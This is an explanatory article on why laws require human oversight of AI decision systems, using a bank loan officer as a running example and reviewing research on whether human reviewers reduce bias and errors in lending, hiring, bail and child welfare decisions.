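# Why require human oversight of AI? Bias mitigation, moral responsibility and empathy as reasons

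## What is human oversight of AI, and what reasons are given for requiring it?

Human oversight of AI means that people deliberately supervise an AI system while it is in use and can understand, question, overrule or stop it. Many laws and policies require it for systems whose output can deprive someone of a job, a benefit, a loan or their liberty. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents on the oversight of government algorithms, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires oversight for every system that the Act classes as high-risk. What the human has to do varies. Green found that only seven of the 41 documents required the human contribution to be "meaningful", and a reviewer who glances at the screen and changes nothing might satisfy some of the others.

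Three reasons for requiring human oversight recur: a person can catch the system's bias and errors, bear moral responsibility for the decision, and bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) drew this grouping from a review of writing in law, ethics and computing. The reasons are easy to confuse because policymakers usually expect one reviewer to do all three.

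For example, a bank might buy an AI system that scores loan applicants on their income, debts and repayment history, and recommends whether to accept or refuse each one. A loan officer must approve each decision before it reaches the applicant.

### The people and their positions

Under the AI Act, the software company that develops the scoring system and puts it on the market is the provider. The bank, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer. A bank that built its own system would be both. The loan officer is the overseer, the person who carries out the oversight.

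The officer is also a human in the loop, someone who must act on each decision before it takes effect. If the bank instead sent out the system's decisions every evening, except any she stopped, she would be a human on the loop, someone who monitors a system that acts by itself and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. If the officer is ill or overwhelmed, applications pile up under the first arrangement, while under the second all the system's decisions take effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a position "over the loop" for people who set a system's objectives and review its aggregate performance, and who therefore notice harm to an individual late.

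The term "in the loop" is not used uniformly. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) apply it to anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, including people whom others would describe as "on the loop", and they deliberately do not require that the person be good at the job. They argue that lawmakers regularly put people into automated processes without making sure those people can do what the law expects of them.

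A loan officer who clicks "approve" is in the loop but may not be overseeing anything. Baum and Laux use "overseer" only for someone the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and they define oversight as a role on the loop. In their view, an officer who must sign every decision and also watch for the system's failures has two jobs, and signing may make her lose the critical distance she needs to watch for failures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stay closer to ordinary usage in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, treating the human in the loop as one common way of providing oversight. The practical demands are much the same under either definition. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU institutions' handling of personal data, summarises them in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): the overseer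 needs a means of overriding the system, the information to judge its output, the freedom to act on that judgement, and intentions that fit the role.

Even an officer who has all of this may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. If the scores have looked right on two hundred files in a row, the officer has little reason to read the next one closely, and even less if she has a quota to meet. The EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process has in effect become automated, even if the official procedure describes it differently.

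A stricter definition came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as "deliberate" activity by people who aim to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the role and trained a person for it, so a clerk who happens to notice a mistake is not an overseer. The work can also be spread across an organisation. At the bank, the loan officer would correct individual scores as they came up, an analyst would look for drift or uneven approval rates across months of decisions, and a compliance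 officer would check that the bank was meeting its legal obligations.

Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. This definition works well for designing a safety process, but it is not neutral between the reasons for oversight, so it cannot be used to decide which of them are sound. Suppose a loan officer makes the bank's decisions no more accurate and no less biased, but will answer to every refused applicant for the refusal. By this measure she has achieved rather little. Someone who values responsibility for its own sake would reply that she has done the main thing the bank needed her for.

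### Where the requirement came from

Pilots and the operators of nuclear and industrial plants supervised automatic controls to prevent accidents for decades before automated loan scoring became a concern. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out why this job is awkward. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly.

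The debate over autonomous weapons made the "loop" terms for human control more precise. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, a human on the loop can override the weapon's action, and a weapon with the human out of the loop needs no human input. Accidents are one concern with these weapons, and responsibility for killing is another. In 2021, the European Parliament adopted a report insisting on meaningful human control of AI-enabled weapons. Corrêa and colleagues read this as an effort to keep humans responsible for the loss of life.

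Data protection law added a concern for the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, described the rule as part of an emerging legal response to machine decision-making, and saw American law, especially criminal justice, moving in the same direction. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, traced the historical roots of the European approach and the role of dignity in it. Dignity is a separate concern from accuracy, since an applicant may resent being refused by a machine even when the refusal is correct.

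In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers to a worker who labels examples so that a system can learn from them. The same term is used for a person who oversees a system, which is a different role, and this has caused some confusion.

### Oversight as a route to fairness

Corrêa and colleagues bring bias, responsibility and empathy under the single heading of fairness, and give the word a different sense for each.

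The most familiar sense of fairness is non-discrimination. Bias is a systematic tendency, in a system or a person, to treat some groups worse without good reason, and the overseer is supposed to counteract it. Corrêa and colleagues give an example from border control, where AI systems search airline passenger records for possible criminals. The output is only a probability, so a police officer reviews it before anyone investigates the passenger further. They also distinguish individual fairness, where people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, from group fairness, where different demographic groups receive proportionally similar outcomes. The loan officer is better placed to protect individual fairness. She can notice that two near-identical applicants have very different scores, but she cannot tell from a single file whether the bank refuses one ethnic group more often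 than another.

Plain errors also belong under bias mitigation, although not every error is a bias. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes a credit-scoring system that rejects an adult because of a mistake in the age on file, which need not have anything to do with a group. A human might spot the mistake from the applicant's photograph.

Fairness as accountability starts from the legal fact that an AI system is not a legal person, so no court can hold it liable. It also cannot compensate victims or be deterred by punishment, and compensation and deterrence are two of the main purposes of liability. If a doctor reviews and confirms an AI system's diagnosis and the diagnosis harms the patient, the doctor can be held to account. The argument moves rather quickly between moral responsibility, accountability and liability. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Accountability is the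 duty to explain and justify a decision to others and to face consequences for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay or otherwise answer for harm, and it can exist without moral blame. A loan applicant wrongly refused by a bank could sue the bank, which is a legal entity with money, even if it employed no loan officers. Some person or organisation must be liable because an AI system cannot be, but it does not follow that a human being must approve each loan. To show that, the argument needs a more specific claim about moral responsibility.

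Fairness as empathy concerns circumstances that the data leave out. Corrêa and colleagues define empathy as the ability to understand and react to other people's emotions and circumstances. A teacher who talks to a failing student may discover an undiagnosed learning disability, and can then extend a deadline or change the form of assessment. A manager may make allowances for an employee who misses targets after a bereavement, whereas a system that tracked only performance would flag the employee for a penalty. The loan officer might learn that an applicant missed three payments while nursing a dying parent. Corrêa and colleagues accept that empathy and fairness are distinct, since fairness requires consistent standards and empathy means responding to the particular person. The two can conflict, because an officer who makes an exception for an applicant who explains his circumstances may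 be unfair to another who doesn't mention his own.

| Aim | What it tries to secure | For whom | What would count as success at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias mitigation (fairness as non-discrimination) | Decisions free of error and of unjustified differences between groups | Applicants, above all those in groups that the system treats worse | Fewer wrong or discriminatory decisions with the officer than without her |
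| Moral responsibility (fairness as accountability) | A person who can explain the decision and answer for it | Anyone whom the decision harms, and the wider public | Someone with real control over the decision justifies it and faces the consequences if it was wrong |
| Empathy (fairness as attention to circumstances) | A hearing for facts and needs that the data omit | The individual applicant | The officer learns of relevant circumstances and gives them proper weight |

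These are claims about the purpose of oversight, not evidence that it works. Corrêa and colleagues list ways it fails, including when reviewers have too little time, training or authority. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls oversight an important safeguard but no "silver bullet", and says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production.

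Other reasons for oversight include safety, autonomy and transparency. Safety means preventing injury and damage, as when a driver takes over from a failing autopilot. Autonomy is people's capacity to determine their own lives, which the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines on AI linked to human oversight. Transparency means making a system's workings intelligible, and an overseer who can interpret its output may contribute to this. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop might play. Bias mitigation, responsibility and empathy deserve separate treatment because each bears directly on whether a decision is fair to the person it affects. The case for safety largely repeats the case for catching errors, with physical harm in place of unfair treatment, and transparency is mostly a means to the other aims. Autonomy is harder to set aside, but in a case like the bank's, much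 of the argument for it rests on the applicant's wish to be heard and answered by someone, which the arguments from empathy and responsibility already address.

### Instrumental and non-instrumental reasons

Reasons for oversight under any of the three aims can be instrumental, meaning they depend on oversight producing better outcomes, or non-instrumental, meaning they would hold even if outcomes were no better. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, observed that writers on the human in the loop had mostly asked whether human involvement makes decisions safer or more accurate, or whether it serves values such as legitimacy and dignity that do not depend on accuracy.

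Brennan-Marquez and colleagues take a clear example of an instrumental reason for oversight from work by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and others. A machine-learning system classed pneumonia patients who also had asthma as low risk. These patients had in fact done well in the past, because doctors had given them much better care than other patients received. A hospital that trusted the classification might have withdrawn that care. A doctor who knows what asthma does to the lungs would see the mistake. That is an excellent reason to keep her involved, though it weakens as engineers learn to remove such mistakes.

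Whether a reason is instrumental depends on what counts as an outcome. Judges must step aside if they appear partial, even when they are not. This rule protects public faith in the courts, whatever its effect on the case. If public faith counts as an outcome, the rule is instrumental, and so is nearly everything else. The distinction is more useful if "outcomes" means only the quality of the decisions: how often they are wrong, whom they harm, and how the harm is distributed across groups.

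One way to sort the reasons is to ask which would still apply if the loan officer made no difference to the results. If the bank's decisions with her over a year were the same as those the system would have made alone, bias mitigation would give the bank no reason to keep her, except perhaps as insurance against worse years to come. Insurance is also an instrumental reason, so bias mitigation is wholly instrumental.

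The argument from responsibility has an instrumental and a non-instrumental version. *Society-in-the-Loop* offers the instrumental one, that a person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has an incentive to prevent it. Whether this is true of loan officers is an empirical question, and a year of identical decisions would be evidence against it. On the non-instrumental version, a bank that refuses someone a loan owes her a person who made the decision and can defend it to her as their own, whether or not that person improved the decision.

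The reasons based on empathy divide in the same way. The instrumental one is that a loan officer who listens may discover facts that the score missed, and so turn away fewer applicants who would have repaid. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends the stronger claim that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the ideal that each case be judged on its own merits and not by generalisation from earlier cases. A scoring system works by generalising from past borrowers, so if Binns is right, making it more accurate brings it no closer to judging the applicant as an individual.

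## How could a human reviewer reduce an AI system's bias and errors?

A loan officer reduces the number of errors only if she is usually right when she overrides the system. She might be, even if the system is more accurate overall.

A reviewer may know something that the system's data leave out. A loan officer, for example, may have heard that an applicant's employer is about to close. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A doctor's bedside observations do not appear in the records that an AI system learns from, so the two kinds of evidence together may justify treating a rare disease when neither would alone. Combining them is most useful when they overlap least. When they overlap a lot, people tend to count the same evidence twice. A loan officer who sees heavy debts in the file and then a low score may treat them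 as two separate warnings, even though the debts lowered the score.

The officer and the system may also make mistakes on different applicants, even if both work from the same file. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes an imaginary diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the diagnoses are yes-or-no and the doctors' errors are unrelated to the system's, then in 1,000 cases the doctors would correctly diagnose 80 of the 100 patients the system got wrong and misdiagnose 180 of the 900 it got right. Errors would fall from 100 to 20 if the doctors could identify those 80 cases and overrule the system only there, but would double to 200 if they overruled it every time they disagreed.

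Some of the 80 may be easy to pick out because something about the case is plainly odd. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after an example of Paul Meehl's. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include them. But people can start to see exceptions where there are none, and an officer who treats every second applicant as a special case will overturn a lot of good decisions.

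### Detecting a bad output

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the reviewer's task with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice physical signals such as a faint tone. For the loan officer, the signal is an error in the system's output, and each file she reviews has one of four outcomes.

| | She overrides the output | She lets it stand |
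|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The output is correct | False alarm | Correct rejection |

How often each happens depends on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and her threshold, which is how much evidence of an error she needs before she acts. Lowering the threshold gives her more hits but also more false alarms. To get more hits and fewer false alarms at once, she has to become more sensitive.

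Simple accuracy figures don't separate the two, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). If a system is right 98% of the time, an officer who approves everything unread is also right 98% of the time, despite having no sensitivity.

Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into steps that can each go wrong. Signs of an error have to reach the overseer, who then has to notice them and interpret them correctly. If an officer sees only a final score, with no indication of how uncertain it is, the first step fails through no fault of her own.

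A reviewer's threshold for calling a decision biased can shift for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught online participants a simple merit rule for pay rises, then asked them to flag any decisions by a panel of supervisors that looked biased. Participants were readier to flag a refusal than an award. The harm done by a decision strongly affected their threshold but had only a small effect on their sensitivity. A loan officer with the same habit would catch more wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals, but she would also overturn more correct refusals. Jakob and colleagues add that training people to spot signs of discrimination helps with sensitivity, while fixing a badly placed threshold may require correcting their beliefs about how common discrimination is.

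### When review reduces the number of errors

Let *e* be the share of cases in which the system is wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. In the terms above, *d* is her hit rate and *f* her false-alarm rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the errors she removes and the right side is the errors she adds, both as a share of all cases.

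Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 decisions made by an AI system, correcting 50% of its errors and wrongly overriding 5% of its correct decisions. If the system makes 100 errors, she corrects 50 but wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct decisions, leaving 95 errors. If the system makes only 20 errors, she corrects 10 but wrongly overrides 49 of the 980 correct decisions, leaving 59. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the more accurate system gives her fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to override. At these rates, her review reduces the total number of errors only if the system errs in more than about 9% of cases.

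The officer could do better by requiring stronger evidence before she overrides the system. Signal detection theory usually represents the evidence as two overlapping bell curves, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. On that model, if her sensitivity stayed the same and she raised her threshold until she overrode only 1% of correct outputs, she would still catch about 25% of errors. The table compares the two thresholds, again with invented figures.

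| System's error rate | Officer's threshold | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lower (*d* = 50%, *f* = 5%) | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 10% | Higher (*d* = 25%, *f* = 1%) | 100 | 25 | 9 | 84 |
| 2% | Lower (*d* = 50%, *f* = 5%) | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| 2% | Higher (*d* = 25%, *f* = 1%) | 20 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Caution helps at both error rates, but with the more accurate system the officer still does more harm than good. To break even with that system, she would have to override only about five files in a thousand, and about half of those overrides would be mistakes.

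Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a related result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Suppose the system is more accurate than the reviewer, and she never overrides an output that matches her own judgement. Then the two together are more accurate than either alone exactly when most of her overrides are right. In the first illustration, 50 of the officer's 95 overrides are right, which is just enough. With the better system, only 10 of 59 are right, which is too few.

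Campagner and colleagues then checked seven sets of clinical data in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's output and gave a final answer. In four of the seven, the doctors' overrides were wrong more often than right. In one dataset, twelve radiologists reading knee scans corrected 203 of a simulated system's 306 errors but turned 249 of its correct outputs into errors. In another, 21 endoscopists judging bowel lesions from video clips corrected about 42% of a real system's errors and turned about 5.5% of its correct outputs into errors. These rates are close to the loan officer's in the first illustration. The endoscopists clearly reduced the total number of errors because their system was wrong in 27% of cases.

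The break-even formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, although a better system may leave errors that are harder to spot, and a reviewer may override it less once she trusts it. The formula also gives every error the same weight. If each error the officer corrected were five times as serious as each one she added, her 10 corrections with the better system would just outweigh her 49 mistakes. That could happen in a hospital, where a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan. It is less obvious at a bank, where her corrections and her mistakes would both include refusals and approvals.

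The formula compares the reviewed system with the system alone, which is the right comparison for a bank that could do without the officer. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) notes that a combined system can also be a success if it beats only the unaided human. A bank that had previously relied on officers alone might be pleased with the result even if the officers made the system's decisions worse.

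What a reviewer can correct also depends on her powers. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish three set-ups: a person who can only stop the process, a person who takes one final action at the end, and a person who works back and forth with the system. A loan officer who can only stop the process can block a wrongful refusal but cannot approve the loan. An officer who takes the final action can approve it. If she can also correct the income figure and run the score again, she may not need to override the system's decision.

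The order of work also matters. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who receive AI advice often cannot tell when it is wrong, and they seldom change their minds when correct advice contradicts them. The paper tests an alternative in which one person judges the case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if the first disagrees with the AI system. This was more accurate than giving people advice, mainly because the second person tended to side with the system when it was right. It was no better at filtering out the system's errors, so a bank that adopted it should expect the improvement to come more from fewer false alarms than from extra hits.

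### How errors can fall while bias grows

A reviewer can reduce the number of errors without reducing bias. In another invented example, the system wrongly refuses 20 of 500 applicants in group A (4%) and 60 of 500 in group B (12%). The officer corrects 15 of the refusals in group A and 10 in group B, and adds no errors of her own. Wrongful refusals fall from 80 to 55, but 5 remain in group A (1%) and 50 in group B (10%), so the gap between the groups grows from 8 to 9 percentage points.

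This can happen even if the officer is not hostile to group B. She may know group A's employers and neighbourhoods better, so a wrong score in that group immediately looks odd to her. In signal detection terms, she is more sensitive to errors in group A than in group B. If she had caught half the errors in each group, the rates would have fallen to 2% and 6%, and the gap would have halved.

It is debatable whether the reviewer has made things worse. Ten people in group B have loans they would not have had without her, and nobody has lost one. Removing her would narrow the gap between the groups by a percentage point, but 25 more people would be wrongly refused. A bank that cared about both errors and equality would keep her and find out why she misses so many errors in group B.

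An officer can also create a gap in error rates where the system had none. If the system wrongly refused 40 applicants in each group and she corrected 30 of those refusals in group A but only 10 in group B, 10 wrongful refusals would remain in group A and 30 in group B. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) makes the general point that an algorithm that is fair in isolation may not be fair in use, because outcomes depend on which people the human follows its recommendations for.

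### Why one file rarely reveals group bias

To find discrimination in a single decision, the officer has to judge that the applicant deserved better and was treated worse because of their group. Jakob and colleagues note that the cases needed for comparison are often missing. For example, someone who sees a civil servant being rude to an immigrant may not know how the civil servant treats everyone else.

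Suppose that the officer reviews ten applicants from each group every week, that the rates of wrongful refusal are still 4% and 12%, and that she recognises every wrongful refusal she sees. In about four weeks out of ten, she would, by chance, see no more wrongful refusals in group B than in group A. Over 500 applicants from each group, the expected totals would be 20 and 60, a difference far too large to put down to luck. An analyst with a spreadsheet would find it, but even an excellent officer who kept no tally might work for months without noticing.

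*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The software used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness, and less money was spent on Black patients because they had less access to care. A doctor reviewing one patient's score might have thought it too low for that patient, but only a comparison of many patients could show that scores were too low for Black patients in general.

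Doctors never reviewed many of the patients. A researcher interviewed in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?* explained that the programme enrolled the top few percent automatically, showed roughly the next half to their doctors, and screened out the bottom 50%. Even a good doctor could not correct the error when the software put a sick patient in the bottom half.

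Software can make some bias visible in individual cases. A counterfactual check asks whether the system would have decided differently if the applicant had belonged to another group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) used such a check to rank hiring decisions for human review. Reviewing the 5% with the largest estimated bias found 55% of all the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% for a random sample of the same size. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts the overseer to potentially unfair outputs as they appear. These tools raise the officer's sensitivity by supplying the comparison that the file lacks. They would do little to reveal the fault in the health software, which could give a Black patient and a White patient with the same expected costs the same score although one was much sicker.

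Someone also has to decide what counts as unfair before a reviewer can detect it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once. An officer looking for individual fairness and one looking for group fairness will flag different files, and each will consider some of the other's flags false alarms.

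### Correcting the model or correcting its outputs

Once someone has found a pattern, the natural remedy is to change the model. The researchers who studied the health software retrained it to predict a combination of health and cost, and HealthExec, a trade publication, reported that this cut the bias by 84%. The original study estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Reviewing individual files more carefully could not have removed it, because so many of the files never reached a reviewer.

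A bank or its provider can look for such patterns before the system goes into use by running it on past applications and comparing the results for different groups. This test is limited because the bank knows which past borrowers repaid but seldom knows whether the people it refused would have repaid, and those are the people a biased system may have wronged.

Changing the model doesn't help an applicant whose employer is about to close, or one whose file contains another person's debts. The loan officer has to catch these cases one at a time. Her overrides can also be useful beyond the individual case if somebody collects them. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report and also passes on any pattern of errors to the people who can retrain the system. If a third of the loan officer's overrides concerned seasonal workers, the analyst would know to check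 the model's decisions about them first.

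## Do human reviewers reduce bias in practice?

Human reviewers sometimes reduce bias, but not reliably. In two large experiments on hiring and lending, people who saw a biased system's recommendations let some or most of the bias through. Studies of American judges and child welfare workers found more mixed results, with some reviewers doing well and many doing harm.

### Lenders and recruiters with a "fair" or a biased system

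*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the experiment closest to the loan officer's situation. In it, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to lend to or hire.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers paid each recruiter according to how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, and each banker according to how much a chosen applicant had repaid. The researchers knew from the task results which applicant in each pair was better.

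Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. About a third decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI system that used all six characteristics and gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" system that left out gender and nationality. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

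The warning had no visible effect. The professionals followed the two systems equally often and rated them as equally fair. Even when a system graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance.

Some of the bias still affected decisions. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while the generic system shifted choices towards men and Germans. The size of the shift towards men is less clear. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), describes a bias against men turning into a bias against women, but the full report's more detailed analysis finds this reversal mainly among male professionals.

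A system that ignores nationality gives a German manager no reason to stop preferring Germans, so this bias unsurprisingly survived. It is harder to explain why the gender bias disappeared. It may have been a weaker preference, since the professionals had rated gender the least important of the six characteristics before they started.

The professionals' independence did not improve their choices. Those who worked alone picked applicants who performed about as well as a random selection would have, and those who used either system did no better. A banker who always followed the generic system would have got back about 120 units per loan, compared with about 115 for the fair system and 107 to 110 for the bankers' own choices. The systems' figures are probably too high, because the researchers had trained both systems on the same 528 applicants.

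Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals. Some were willing to accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. The interviewees generally thought they were better than an AI system at judging each case on its merits, especially at assessing "soft" qualities that come out in an interview. The experiment couldn't test this because participants never met the applicants. The interviewees also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

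Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are. But their views suggest that a loan officer might notice bias in a score and still leave it alone because she does not think correcting it is part of her job.

### Copying a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, found that people followed a system much more closely. The researchers recruited 575 people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, and 528 gave usable data. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. The researchers had matched four of the candidates for quality, two of them White men and two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose more candidates from one group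 than from the other.

Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three rounds, in random order, they saw recommendations that were even-handed, moderately biased or extremely biased. For the moderate bias, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés, then either copied the rate at which the models preferred White candidates or reversed the preference. The extremely biased recommendations always favoured the same group. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates, and how likely participants were to pick more White candidates than others.

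| Recommendations | High-status jobs: system | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: system | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Even-handed | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Extreme bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
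| Extreme bias towards the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the bias was moderate, the participants' choices did not differ significantly from the system's recommendations. They were less willing to follow the system only when it always recommended the same group, and even then they usually did.

Doubting the system gave participants only limited protection from its bias. Some said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. An extreme bias that matched common stereotypes, such as favouring White candidates for high-status jobs, changed these participants' choices by only 4% on average, but an equally extreme bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. People may discount a bias they recognise. If so, a reviewer who is alert to a familiar kind of discrimination could still miss an unfamiliar one.

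Because the four qualified candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by letting the recommendation break the tie. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the applicants differed visibly and the choice affected the professionals' pay, which may be why the professionals followed the advice so much less. Most of the résumé screeners also had little or no hiring experience. Still, recruiters with many applications often have to choose between candidates who are about equally good. Each choice is defensible, so a reviewer who looks at one shortlist at a time will find nothing wrong with it.

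### Judges who override risk scores

In some American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

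It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, partly because some judges are more cautious than others. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved, and compared this with how the people the judge released behaved.

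This comparison is also difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the lenient judges' records to estimate what would have happened if the strict ones had released more people.

They found that the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding it at random. By the break-even test, most judges should not have overridden its recommendations. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

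Arrests are a biased measure of crime if the police arrest some groups more readily than others. If a judge allowed for this, her corrections might look like mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, recommends putting more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates.

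The better and worse judges had similar politics and years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse judges gave more weight to race. The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges showed no such drop.

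Algorithms do not always make better decisions than judges. *Man and machine* describes the first randomised field trial of a pretrial risk score, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but made about as many errors as judges who did not see it, and this held across race and gender. In a 2025 analysis of the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it than the judges did, so replacing the judges with it might have made decisions worse.

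Judges can also add racial bias when they depart from a recommendation. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk score in Kentucky that was supposed to help more people get out of jail before trial. Racial disparities grew because judges ignored lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same score. The judges may sometimes have known relevant facts that the researchers did not, but the review describes bias as a plausible explanation.

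These findings don't look like automation bias, since the review finds little sign that judges rely on scores too much, and the scores' influence in Virginia declined over time. But recommendations do affect judges in ways beyond informing them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient one made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes what a judge stands to lose from a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can presumably point to the algorithm's advice.

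Pressure from voters also affects how judges use algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to their old habits. This complicates the argument that people who will answer for a mistake have an incentive to prevent it, because the incentive made the judges more cautious but not noticeably better at telling which defendants were dangerous.

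### Child welfare workers who corrected the score

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They use a risk score, but for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treated this as a natural experiment and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

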